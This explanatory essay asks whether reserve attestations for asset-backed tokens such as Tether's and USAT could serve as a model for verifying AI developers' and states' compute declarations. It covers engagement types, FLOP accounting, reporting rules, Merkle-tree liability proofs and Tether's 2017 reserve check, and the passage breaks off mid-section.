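# Can reserve attestations for asset-backed tokens serve as a model for verifying declared AI compute?

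## What is a reserve attestation, and what does a declaration of compute claim?

An asset-backed token is a digital token whose issuer says it holds assets, such as dollars or gold, matching the tokens in circulation. Those assets are the issuer's reserve. Holders cannot inspect the reserve, so issuers hire accountants to report on it. An attestation is an accountant's report on one stated claim, usually as of one date. Proof of reserves is a looser term for any procedure meant to show outsiders that a reserve exists, using an accountant's report, cryptography or both.

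A compute declaration is also a statement about something outsiders cannot see. In it, a developer or a state reports how much computing power ("compute") it holds or has used. Regulators already attach legal duties to such figures, and governments may one day attach treaty limits to them, but outsiders usually have only the declarer's word that they are accurate. Accountants have been checking token reserves for years, with mixed results, and their experience may show which parts of a compute declaration an outsider could confirm.

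### The issuer's debt to token holders

A customer gives the issuer a dollar and receives a token. The issuer invests the dollar, typically in short-term government debt, keeps the interest, and promises to pay a dollar when the token is returned, so each token in circulation is a debt. Fortune (2026) put the supply of USDT, the dollar token of the company Tether, at $183 billion in August 2026. Tether also holds about 150 tons of gold to back a separate gold token. The accounting firm KPMG audited Tether and found that its reserves exceeded its liabilities by $6.8 billion. That is less than four cents for each dollar owed, so a 4% error in valuing the reserve would be enough to wipe out the surplus.

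Token holders want outside confirmation because an issuer with a shortfall in its reserve would make the same claims as a sound one. Doubt is also dangerous in itself, because anyone who suspects a shortfall does best to redeem early. If the assets do fall short, the first holders to redeem receive full value and the last may receive very little.

A full reserve does not guarantee that a holder can redeem a token for a dollar on demand. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) describes how redemption also depends on the markets in which an issuer sells or borrows against government debt, the dealers who must have room on their balance sheets to buy it, and the blockchains that move the tokens. A problem with any of these can block redemption while the reserve is intact, so an accountant who confirms the reserve confirms only one of several conditions for redemption.

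### What the accountant promises

How much a reserve report establishes depends on the type of engagement. Under agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the result of each, for instance that the balance on a bank statement equalled the balance in the issuer's ledger on a given day. The accountant draws no conclusion from these results. PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), a staff warning to investors from the US board that oversees auditors, points out that the issuer's own management chooses the steps and nobody vouches that they are sufficient. Readers must judge whether those steps would have exposed a shortfall.

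In an examination, management makes a claim, for example that on 30 June the reserve was worth at least as much as the tokens in circulation, and the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on it. This provides reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not a guarantee. A review is less extensive and provides only limited assurance, with the accountant reporting that they found nothing to contradict the claim. Both cover only what management claimed. If the claim concerns assets on 30 June, the accountant has given no opinion about 1 July, or about debts that the claim leaves out.

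An audit covers a company's whole financial statements, including everything it owns and owes, and ends in an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. The wider scope matters for a reserve because an issuer might borrow cash to fill a gap. Someone who examines only the assets can't tell that cash from any other, but an auditor should also find the loan.

The PCAOB staff distinguish only between audits and everything else. In their view, no proof-of-reserves report gives investors "meaningful assurance", whatever level of assurance the accountant intended. That seems too harsh on a well-scoped examination, which at least ends in an opinion. But their underlying complaint applies to examinations too. No uniform standards govern proof-of-reserves work, so two reports with similar titles can involve quite different checks, and the issuer decides whether the public sees the result.

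### Chips, FLOP and FLOP/s

An AI chip is a processor built or used to train and run AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres. Training is the process by which a model learns from data. Inference is running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can often do both.

The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, and they measure different things. Compute capacity, in FLOP/s, is the rate at which a set of chips can calculate; compute use, in FLOP, is the calculation done over a period. A car's top speed and its odometer reading differ in the same way. A simple product connects them:

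compute use = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 2 × 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Fifty thousand H100s therefore have a capacity of about 10^20 FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, these chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. US officials have used that figure of 10^26 FLOP to identify very large training runs.

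Counting conventions can change these figures by a factor of two or more. The H100's rate of 2 × 10^15 applies to eight-bit numbers, and its rate for sixteen-bit numbers is about half that. Manufacturers also quote higher rates that assume the chip can skip zeros, a feature known as sparsity. A reporting rule that the US government proposed in the Federal Register (2024) excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It did not specify a number format, so the same hardware could have been above or below the reporting threshold depending on the format used.

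### Four claims in one declaration

Suppose a developer states that it has 100,000 AI chips and spent two-thirds of their working time last quarter on inference. Someone checking this would need to establish that the chips exist, that the developer controls them, that it has no others, and that it used them as stated.

Existence is the most familiar of these claims to an accountant. Inspectors can count chips much as auditors count gold bars. Unlike gold, a powered-on chip can also prove its identity through a cryptographic reply, a process called chip attestation. A speaker in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* says this technology already exists and lets processors and network chips show third parties that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

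Control is a separate matter, because a chip in a developer's building can belong to someone else. The developer may have rented it, pledged it to a lender, or borrowed it for the week of the inspection, as a token issuer might borrow cash for its reserve. With cloud computing, the company that owns a data centre and the developer that rents it can each list the same chips in good faith, so adding up their declarations would count those chips twice.

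The comparison with tokens is weaker for completeness, the claim that there are no other chips. A token issuer can mislead by leaving out debts, but leaving out assets would only make it look poorer. A developer or state under a compute limit has a reason to leave out assets, because it can use undeclared chips unobserved. A regulator enforcing the limit would therefore worry more about undeclared chips than about declared assets that don't exist, which are the main concern of accountants who check reserves.

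The claim about use concerns what the chips did over a period, which even a perfect count of the hardware could not establish. Baker and colleagues separate it from completeness in their framework for checking international rules. Verifiers would first test whether declared work happened as described and met the rules. They would then look for undeclared work, both in data centres they know about and in hidden ones. Researchers can work on one problem without the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) offers a way to gather evidence about what declared machines are doing, and places undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope.

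Some useful statements need several of these claims at once. For example, a developer may want to show that it has not trained a model above some threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how it might do so through compute accounting, which combines tamper-resistant records of everything the developer's chips did and shows that no such training run was among them. This works only if the records cover all the relevant chips, so one unlisted data centre would defeat it.

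### Who would make such declarations

The audience affects whether a false figure is likely to be too high or too low. A company seeking investment or a loan benefits from overstating its compute, so its backers should worry about existence and control. When a regulatory threshold or treaty limit applies, the same company has reason to understate its compute, and completeness becomes the main concern.

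Developers and chip owners may also volunteer figures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of a cloud provider that wants to show that no customer is using its chips for an unreported large training run. It warns that some tools for proving such claims could also give a government far-reaching control over AI chips, and suggests limiting the tools to data that the owner chooses to send.

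An agreement between states would require more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists things an international system might verify, including the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption, their computational capability, and how compute is divided between training and inference. It treats self-reporting as a starting point that cannot replace outside checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline how such checks might work. A state would report its data centres, foreign inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure they are not moved, and the operator would then keep a record of what the chips do. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

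In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough for the kind of agreement that rivals such as the United States and China might reach.

### The American rule that never took effect

The United States nearly adopted a standing requirement to declare compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed making the reports routine.

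Under the text in the Federal Register, a company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same requirement would have applied to acquiring a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau thought at most 15 companies were over the thresholds.

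Very little of this dealt with whether the figures were true. The proposal gave companies 14 days to correct an incomplete filing but included no procedure for checking the accuracy of a complete one. The bureau's questions had to cover training activities, model weights, safety test results and other safety matters. Cluster size and location were not on that list, although the executive order had called for both and the bureau could have added them. The Defense Production Act, on which the bureau relied, does let the government check by inspecting a company's books and premises and taking sworn testimony.

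LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the rule would have carried civil and criminal penalties, and expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. That month he also issued an order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requiring agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that conflicted with the new policy. The bureau never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

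### Duties in force in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record the compute used in training, with an exemption for some open-source models. Regulators can request the technical documentation that contains this figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its provider. The provider must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that level. Each compute figure covers a single model. The Act does not require developers to declare how many chips they hold or how much of the chips' time goes to inference.

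The United States has no comparable federal duty to declare compute, and Congress has not enacted any of the frontier AI bills before it. Export law comes closer, but it applies to sellers of chips. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a January 2026 rule requires applicants for licences to ship chips to China and Macau to certify that the products fall below set performance limits. A separate draft rule would have tied export licences to planned computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that it included a lower tier for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

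Ansari compares the European Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements, and finds that all three rely on self-reported compute figures. No jurisdiction among them has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

### Has anyone proposed the comparison?

Nobody appears to have proposed reserve attestation as a model for verifying an AI developer's declared compute. Writers on AI governance have borrowed from finance, but mostly from the rules that require banks to identify their customers, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites as a precedent. Baker and colleagues have an appendix that compares compute accounting with "other kinds of accounting", but it covers counts of data, algorithms, researchers, electricity and water, not financial accounts.

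Gelfond's *Increasing Value From Compute* proposes a currency with cloud computing as its reserve. This would create a new reserve to check, but it would not help verify developers' declarations to regulators. Nillion's *Transforming Telecom Towers into Secure AI Data Centres* describes a commercial scheme that pairs tokens representing shares in a site's computing hardware with signed records of how heavily the hardware is used. The intended audience is investors in the site.

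The closest working comparison is USD.AI, a lending scheme that issues tokens and makes loans against GPUs. *How USD.AI GPU Loans Work* (2025) sets out its checks. The scheme's underwriters establish which chips the borrower is pledging and value them using prices from Nvidia or second-hand brokers. The data centre operator must be able to issue a warehouse receipt acknowledging that it has custody of the hardware, and the borrower needs insurance that names the lender and covers the hardware's full replacement value. The underwriters also look at the contracts under which the chips will earn money. Forkast reports loans of 70 to 80% of the hardware's value. By late August 2026 the scheme reported $265 million in loan reserves, according to The Defiant's *Bullish Provides USD.AI $100 Million Facility for GPU-Backed Loans*.

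These checks test existence and control, and to a lesser degree use, since a loan on idle chips may go unpaid. A lender with a claim on 500 GPUs needs to know that those GPUs are in the building and that no other lender has a claim on them. The checks do not test completeness, because the loan is no less safe if the borrower has 5,000 more GPUs somewhere else.

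## How does an accountant confirm that a token's reserve exists?

An accountant checking a reserve must compare what the issuer holds with what it owes at one moment. How hard that is depends on the asset. Dollars in a bank exist only as an entry in the bank's records, so the accountant must ask the bank. An inspector can weigh gold in a vault. Someone who holds bitcoin can prove it with a digital signature that any computer can check, but it is harder to establish how much of that bitcoin the holder owes to others.

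### Cash and government bills

Anchorage Digital Bank issues USAT, a dollar token that Tether launched to comply with new American rules. The accounting firm Deloitte examined the token's first reserve report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Uses Deloitte for USAT Reserve Report* (2026). Anchorage Digital Bank's later *USAT Reserve Report* (2026), for 31 July, shows the parts of such an examination.

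The process starts with a claim by management. Anchorage's chief executive, chief financial officer and head of accounting signed a statement that the reserve was at least as large as the number of tokens that holders could redeem. They also stated that they had measured both using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Without fixed criteria, an issuer could choose the definition of "tokens outstanding" that made its reserve look most adequate.

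Anchorage set the cut-off at 11:59:59 p.m. Universal Time. Customers buy and redeem tokens around the clock, so the accountant needs the reserve balance and the token count for the same instant. Suppose a customer redeems a million tokens in the evening. An accountant who compared the afternoon's bank balance with the midnight token count would include the million dollars but not the tokens they had backed, and would find a surplus that did not exist.

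Bank statements have their own cut-off times, so someone has to adjust for payments made between those times and the report's. In Circle's *USDC Reserve Report* (2024), which covers another large dollar token, timing and settlement adjustments took $166 million off the reserve for 30 August 2024, leaving a surplus of $74 million. A big enough mistake about which payments fell before the cut-off could have hidden a shortfall.

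The token count begins with a public number, since anyone can read from a blockchain how many tokens exist. The issuer then subtracts tokens that it does not owe anyone money for. Anchorage's figures for 31 July were:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens in existence on two blockchains | 185,524,780 |
| Less: created but not issued to a holder | 10,238,697 |
| Less: locked on one blockchain to create tokens on the other | 40,556 |
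| **Tokens holders could redeem** | **175,245,527** |
| Cash at banks | $17,507,606 |
| Short-term loans secured on US Treasury securities | $158,399,000 |
| **Reserve** | **$175,906,606** |
| **Surplus** | **$661,079** |

Anyone can check the first line without help. The second takes more trust, because a token that the issuer has created but not yet sold looks much like any other. The accountant therefore has to test whether the issuer controls the addresses that hold the unsold tokens.

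About 90% of the reserve was a single loan. Anchorage lent $158.4 million to an American broker-dealer on Friday 31 July, with Treasury securities as collateral and repayment due the following Monday. The accountants signed their report on 28 August, 25 days after repayment was due, so the report described an asset that the issuer should already have turned back into cash or lent out again. Circle's reserve included Treasury bills with later maturity dates, and its report lists each one by its CUSIP, the identification number of an American security. An accountant can match each number against the custodian's records.

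To confirm a bank balance, the accountant should get it from the bank. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the standard on confirmations for American auditors, the auditor chooses which accounts to confirm, writes to the bank and receives the answer directly from it. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor has to ask the bank to resend the reply directly to the auditor. A form on which the bank fills in the balance may give better evidence than one on which it only agrees with a stated figure. The auditor should look out for replies that come from an unexpected address or lack a signature, and should consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead. The auditor can instead view the account on the bank's secure website.

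Under the standard, auditors should also consider asking the bank about credit lines, guarantees and other debts. The bank's answer could reveal that the issuer had filled the reserve with borrowed cash.

However, *AS 2310* applies to audits of financial statements. In an examination like Anchorage's, the accountants use their own judgement to choose their procedures. Anchorage's accountants did not list theirs, so an outsider cannot tell whether they wrote to the bank or what they asked, and has to trust the work behind the opinion. Friedman LLP (2017), in an early report on Tether, did list its steps, so readers could see what it had left out. The firm compared bank balances with Tether's books, and token totals with a public blockchain website, but did not review the terms of the bank accounts. It declined to say whether those steps were sufficient.

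In a one-sentence opinion, Anchorage's accountants concluded that management's claim "is fairly stated, in all material respects", which allows for errors too small to affect a reader's decisions. They gave no opinion on whether Anchorage had obeyed the law, met its contractual obligations to customers or kept effective internal controls. The AICPA's criteria originally covered only figures at a single point in time. AICPA (2026) added a second part, on controls over token operations, in January 2026.

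### Gold

Gold bars carry serial numbers, so the basic document is a list of bars. JPMorgan Chase, a vault operator, prepared one such list, *Bullion Weightlist* (2022), for a gold fund, which needs the same proof as a gold token. In the 282-page list, the bank confirms that 20,209 bars, containing about 8.1 million troy ounces, "are allocated in the name of" the fund's issuer. Allocation means that particular bars belong to the client, who would otherwise have only a general claim on the bank for some quantity of gold.

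An inspector takes such a list to the vault. A report published by Dubois Gold (2026) describes a small inspection of 17 bars. The inspectors compared each bar's serial number, refinery mark and certificate with the vault's list and found no differences. The vault did not let them take photographs. Two of the boxes were unsealed when the inspectors arrived, and the vault asked them to leave those boxes that way. The findings applied only to the time and place of the inspection. That limit matters for the unsealed boxes, because someone could have opened one the next day without leaving any sign.

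Large vaults hold too many items for inspectors to check every detail. At a vault in Wyoming in July 2026, the inspection company Bureau Veritas (2026) counted all 11,181 bars and coins but checked serial numbers for only ten randomly chosen customer accounts. A sample of that size would probably expose widespread errors but could easily miss rarer ones. If one account in twenty had a wrong serial number, ten random accounts would all look correct about 60% of the time.

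Inspectors also weigh the gold. In a June 2026 inspection for a different client, Bureau Veritas (2026) used one scale accurate to a gram for large bars, which weigh roughly 12.5 kilograms, and another accurate to a hundredth of a gram for small ones. It recorded when an outside party had last calibrated each scale. It found nothing wrong with the metal but did find six administrative errors, which the vault corrected. Some of the client's gold was in transit or in accounts with partner firms, so the inspectors could not weigh it. They instead compared one set of records with another, which is closer to what an accountant does with cash.

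Weighing the gold can show very precisely whether it matches the number of tokens. Matrixdock's *Reserve Transparency Built Through Continuous Operation* (2026), a press release from the issuer of a gold token, describes inspections at three vaults in Singapore and Hong Kong. Bureau Veritas weighed and measured 508 gold bars totaling 16,331.184 ounces, against 16,331.179 tokens, a surplus of about a sixth of a gram. The three visits took place over 12 days, long enough to move bars between vaults, so the close match is weak evidence unless someone also checked that no serial number appeared on two vaults' lists.

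Weighing a bar does not establish its purity, which the industry measures as fineness, the parts of gold per thousand parts of metal. The World Gold Council's *Gold Dealer Assurance Standard* distinguishes a bar's gross weight from its gold content, which excludes other metals. Measuring a bar's dimensions as well as its weight gives its density and exposes most cheap substitutes, but not tungsten, which is almost exactly as dense as gold. An assay, in which a laboratory tests a sample of the metal, would establish the bar's purity. But sampling damages the bar, and testing thousands of bars would be slow, so inspectors usually rely on the refiner's stamp. Matrixdock's bars come from refiners accredited by the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), the trade body that sets the standard for large bars. An inspector who relies on the stamp has to trust the refiner's work, the association's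 supervision of the refiner, and the vault's precautions against counterfeit bars.

Finally, an accountant compares the gold with the tokens in circulation. Paxos' *Pax Gold Attestations* describes monthly examinations for the Pax Gold token, and KPMG has carried them out since February 2025. The comparison is simpler than for dollar-backed tokens. Each token stands for one ounce of gold, so the accountant does not need a market price.

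### Crypto-assets

A bitcoin address has a private key, a secret number that lets its owner spend the coins there. The owner can also use the key to sign a message. Anyone can check the signature against the public address without learning the key, then look up the address's balance on the blockchain. This doesn't require an accountant or confirmation from a bank or vault.

A signature shows that whoever has the key agreed to take part, but not who owns the coins or whether the owner has already promised them to a lender. Bitcoin Optech's *Proof of reserves*, a technical guide, points out that a custodian with no coins could pay someone else to sign for it. The signature and the balance would both be genuine, but the coins would belong to the other party.

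The signed message should also show that the signature is recent. Martin Monperrus, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, tested several exchanges' proofs by hand in 2024. The exchange OKX had signed an undated message that amounted to "I am an OKX address". Monperrus explains in *verify proof of reserves* that such a message shows only that OKX once controlled the key, which it might have lost since. If the message includes something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the identifier of the latest block on the blockchain, the signature must be more recent than that block.

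### Proving what a custodian owes

Anyone can count a dollar token's debts on the blockchain, but the assets are harder to verify. For an exchange that holds customers' bitcoin, the debts are harder to verify, because they are recorded in the exchange's private database while the assets are on the blockchain. Publishing the database would expose every customer, so the exchange can use a Merkle tree to commit to the whole list of debts while showing each customer only a small part of it.

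The tree relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. Changing the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that produce the same one. Suppose a custodian owes bitcoin to four customers: 2 to Anna, 5 to Boris, 3 to Clara and 6 to Dinesh. It makes an entry for each, consisting of the balance and a hash of the balance, the customer's identifier and a random number. The random number stops outsiders from guessing names and balances until they find a match. The custodian then joins the entries in pairs:

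```
                 16  (root)
               /     \
             7         9
           /   \     /   \
          2     5   3     6
       Anna Boris Clara Dinesh
```

Each joined entry contains the sum of the two below it and a hash of both:

joined entry = ( left sum + right sum, hash of [left hash, left sum, right hash, right sum] )

The custodian publishes only the top entry, called the root. Here the root commits the custodian to debts of 16 bitcoin, and the custodian signs for addresses that hold at least that much.

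Anna can now check her balance. She computes her entry from her identifier, her random number and her 2 bitcoin. The custodian gives her the entry beside hers, without Boris's name, and she combines the two to get the left-hand entry, with a sum of 7. The custodian then gives her the right-hand entry, with a sum of 9, and she combines it with the left-hand entry to get a root with a sum of 16. If her root matches the published one, the total includes her 2 bitcoin. If the custodian had recorded her balance as 1, the hashes would not match.

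Nobody can tell from the tree whether the list is complete. Suppose the custodian leaves Dinesh out and publishes a total of 10. Anna, Boris and Clara all run the check successfully, so a custodian with 10 bitcoin looks solvent although it owes 16. Only Dinesh could discover the omission, and he would have to ask for a proof that the custodian cannot supply.

The protection depends on how many customers check that their accounts were included. If each customer checks with probability *p* and the custodian leaves out *k* of them at random, the chance that none of them notices is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 5% of customers checking, a custodian that omitted 100 accounts would escape notice less than 1% of the time, but one that omitted a single very large account would escape notice 95% of the time. A custodian could lower its risk further by choosing an account that nobody had opened for years.

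A custodian could show the same entry to two customers with equal balances and count the debt only once. To prevent this, Bitcoin Optech recommends giving each customer a unique identifier so that they can recognise their own entry. The custodian could also show different customers different trees, unless it publishes a single root where everyone can see it. A 2014 post on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist criticised most discussions for assuming that the custodian would "somehow" do this.

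A custodian might also invent a fifth customer with a balance of minus 6, which would reduce the total to 10 while leaving all four real entries in place. Obici's *PoRv2* describes how the security firm OtterSec guards against this in a system it built with the exchange Backpack. The system uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the published total equals the sum of all balances on the list and that no customer's net balance is negative. OtterSec generated the proofs for 750,000 customers in under eight minutes on an Apple computer.

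Customers may still owe one currency if their other holdings are worth more than the debt, so the result depends on prices. OtterSec's software prints the prices it used and leaves the user to check them. It also prints a warning that it cannot guarantee the list includes every customer.

The method in the example isn't fully private, because Anna learns that another customer has 5 bitcoin. *Provisions*, a 2015 paper, says that the first scheme of this kind, by the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell, leaked information about the number and size of accounts. The paper proposes a scheme that hides customers' balances, the exchange's total and which addresses belong to the exchange. Several exchanges that run this scheme at the same time can also rule out collusion, such as presenting the same coins.

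An accountant with access to the exchange's database could still compare it with the tree and look for missing customers, which no single customer can do. How much weight this deserves is disputed. *Proof of Reserves* (Carter, 2020; last updated in 2023), a list by the venture investor Nic Carter, put the exchange Kraken in the top category, partly because an accounting firm had assisted with its proof. Monperrus called Kraken's procedure "theater" because customers could download only their own part of the tree and Kraken had not released code for checking it. Monperrus's view is more convincing if the aim is to do without trust, but an accountant's comparison with the database addresses missing customers, which Monperrus's own tests could not do.

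### Automated feeds

Some issuers publish reserve figures on a blockchain through an automated feed, which programs there can read and act on. A feed may update far more often than an accountant reports. In most cases it relays a figure from another source without checking it, although its name can suggest otherwise.

Chainlink, a leading feed operator, lists three sources for data on assets held off the blockchain in its *Proof of Reserve Feeds* documentation. An accounting firm or other third party may verify the reserve and supply a total, the bank or custodian may supply its own records, or the issuer may supply the figure from its own server. When the figure comes from the issuer's server, Chainlink warns of additional risks and disclaims responsibility for accuracy. RedStone's *Proof of Reserve* similarly describes an operator that obtains data from custodians, bank statements or outside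 accountants and then publishes it.

The source of a reserve figure matters more than how often it is updated. Electronic Payments International describes a Chainlink feed for which the accounting firm Harris & Trotter calculates the value of the reserve and supplies the total automatically. That feed is only as reliable as the firm's evidence. If an accountant examined a reserve once a month, a feed that repeated the result every minute would still be up to a month out of date. A direct connection to a bank removes that delay and gives the issuer fewer chances to alter the figure, but it cannot show whether the issuer borrowed the cash.

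Holding a reserve on a blockchain does not by itself prove that the issuer controls it. A feed can correctly add up the balances of a list of addresses, but someone has to supply the list. Chainlink's *Proof of Reserve Feed Addresses* warns that an issuer that reports its own addresses could inflate the total by including other people's addresses if nobody has verified who controls them.

### Carter's argument and the remaining trust

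Carter (2023) argues in *Proof of Reserves for Policymakers* that crypto-assets are the only assets whose ownership one person can prove to another without a third party. Dollars require confirmation from a bank, and gold requires an assay or reliance on a body such as the LBMA. Carter concludes that lawmakers could hold crypto exchanges to a higher standard of proof than any earlier kind of custodian.

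Carter has a financial interest in that conclusion. CoinDesk's *Nic Carter* lists Carter as a partner at Castle Island Ventures, which invests in the industry, and a co-founder of Coinmetrics, which sells blockchain data. The technical distinction is still sound if "ownership" means control of a key. Carter concedes that a proof of reserves does not show that an exchange has sole control of its coins or has no large hidden debts.

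Carter's replies to two common objections are less convincing. The first objection is that the coins may be borrowed. Carter argues that large transfers would be visible on the blockchain and that daily proofs would make borrowing pointless. That deals with one-day loans, but coins borrowed for a year would pass every daily proof. The second objection is that some customers may be hidden. Carter expects zero-knowledge proofs to make this problem largely obsolete, but Obici, whose firm built such a system, says the proof cannot guarantee that the list of customers is complete.

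Later in 2023, Carter backed a bill to require these proofs and said it would ensure that a covert insolvency like that of the exchange FTX "can never again occur" (Office of Senator Tillis, 2023). The bill would also have kept customers' money separate from the exchange's own, which helps. But the promise still goes well beyond what Carter's article supports.

Carter counted eleven large exchanges that had published proofs in the months before the article, covering 73% of their assets on average. A clean result for crypto-assets shows that someone with the right keys signed for coins worth at least as much as the listed debts. If the signed message included a recent block, the signature was also recent. Anyone relying on the result must still trust that the coins belong to the exchange and that the list includes everyone it owes.

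For gold, a clean inspection shows that bars matching the list were in the vault that day and, if the inspectors weighed them, that they had the stated weight. Unless someone assays the metal, the accountant relies on the refiner for its purity. The accountant relies on the vault operator's records for who owns the bars, and a dishonest operator could confirm to two clients that each owns the same bar.

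A clean report on cash means that an accountant obtained enough evidence to believe the money was in the account at the cut-off. Almost all of that evidence comes from the bank. An accountant who doubts the balance can only ask the bank again or compare the balance with other records, whereas they could test a gold bar directly.

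## Why have attestations repeatedly missed absent or unusable reserves?

An accountant can confirm a bank balance correctly and still leave readers with a false picture of the reserve. The money may have arrived that morning or may leave the next day, and an investment the issuer lists as cash may take months to sell. Outsiders know about the main cases because regulators and courts later obtained bank records and internal messages that went well beyond the accountants' reports.

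### A date that the issuer chose

Tether's 2017 reserve check followed trouble getting banking services. In March of that year, the American bank Wells Fargo stopped clearing payments for Tether and for Bitfinex, a crypto exchange with the same owners and managers. Tether then had no formal banking relationship for six months, according to *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*, an article from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists.

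Tether kept issuing tokens anyway. *In the Matter of Tether Holdings Limited*, a 2021 settlement order by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reports that about 110 million tokens were in circulation on 1 June and 442 million on 15 September. Tether kept some of the matching dollars in a trust account under its general counsel's name, which never held more than $61.5 million. Bitfinex held most of the rest in its own accounts, mixed with its operating money and its customers' deposits.

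After rumours spread that summer that Tether was in difficulty, the company hired the accounting firm Friedman LLP to check its reserve as of 15 September. Tether picked the date, so its principals knew it in advance. That day, Tether opened a new bank account and Bitfinex transferred $382,064,782 into it. Friedman checked the balance that evening.

A day earlier, the money in the trust account could have covered at most 14% of the tokens, but by the evening of the 15th, the accounts appeared to cover all of them. The New York Attorney General, who also investigated, concluded that no reader would have guessed that the cash had "only been placed in Tether's account as of the very morning" of the check. The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million* (2021) quotes the finding.

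It is not clear that Tether borrowed this money for the day. The CFTC calls the $382 million "reserve funds" that Bitfinex had been holding, while the New York investigators point out that Tether's books recorded it as a debt that Bitfinex owed. Either way, the transfer reduced Tether's exposure to Bitfinex. If the exchange had collapsed on 14 September, Tether would have had to compete with Bitfinex's customers for the money, but by the next evening the cash was in Tether's own account.

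Friedman looked at balances on a single evening, so it could not tell whether the money was a debt Bitfinex had just repaid or a loan due back the next morning. Requesting a bank statement for the previous month would have revealed that the account did not exist then, which should have prompted Friedman to ask where the money came from.

The CFTC's order lists as a separate misleading omission Tether's failure to disclose that it knew the date of the review in advance. Even if Friedman had reported every figure accurately, readers would have needed that fact to judge how far to rely on the figures.

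### What random dates would have caught

The order also shows how Tether might have fared if someone else had chosen the date. For the 791 days from 2 September 2016 to 1 November 2018, the CFTC compared the tokens in circulation with the ordinary currency in accounts held in Tether's name or in trust for it. The accounts held enough to cover the tokens on 218 of those days, or 27.6% of the time.

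An accountant who picked one of those days at random would therefore have had a 27.6% chance of finding enough money. If the accountant had picked three days independently, Tether would have had about a 2% chance (0.276³) of passing every check. But Tether could pass any check whose date it knew in advance, as long as it could get the money for that day.

The same calculation works for any issuer. If the reserve is sufficient on a share *q* of days, the chance of passing *n* random checks is *q*^*n*. Random dates are therefore much better at exposing a chronic shortfall than a rare one:

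| Share of days with a sufficient reserve | One announced date | One random date | Three random dates | Twelve random dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% (Tether, 2016–2018) | 100% | 27.6% | 2.1% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 73% | 28% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

*Chance that the issuer passes every check*

These figures assume that the issuer learns each date only after it has passed. For cash, this is possible because banks record every day's closing balance. An accountant can choose in October which days in September to check, when the issuer can no longer change the balances. Even a day's notice would make the test unreliable, since Bitfinex needed only a day to move the $382 million.

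For its second review, in 2018, Tether hired a law firm to compare the balances of two bank accounts with the tokens in circulation on 1 June. The firm used information that Tether supplied or that anyone could read on the blockchain. In October, Tether announced that the firm had confirmed full backing through a "random date balance inspection". The CFTC does not say who chose the date. Even if it was chosen at random, a single date was weak evidence, and the result was four and a half months old when Tether published it.

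### Money that left after the check

Tether and Bitfinex had come to rely on Crypto Capital, an unlicensed payment company in Panama. By July 2018 it held over a billion dollars for the two firms, which their shared chief financial officer described as more than 80% of their money. They had no written agreement with Crypto Capital covering these accounts. They did not receive all of its account statements, so they kept their own ledger of what they believed it held.

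Then Bitfinex found that it could not withdraw its money from Crypto Capital. According to the ACAMS article, its contact there offered excuses that included tax complications, bankers on holiday and typing errors in wire instructions. Authorities in Poland and Portugal had frozen some of the funds. Bitfinex needed cash to pay customers who were withdrawing, so Tether sent it $400 million between late August and the end of September. Bitfinex later repaid Tether by handing back 400 million tokens.

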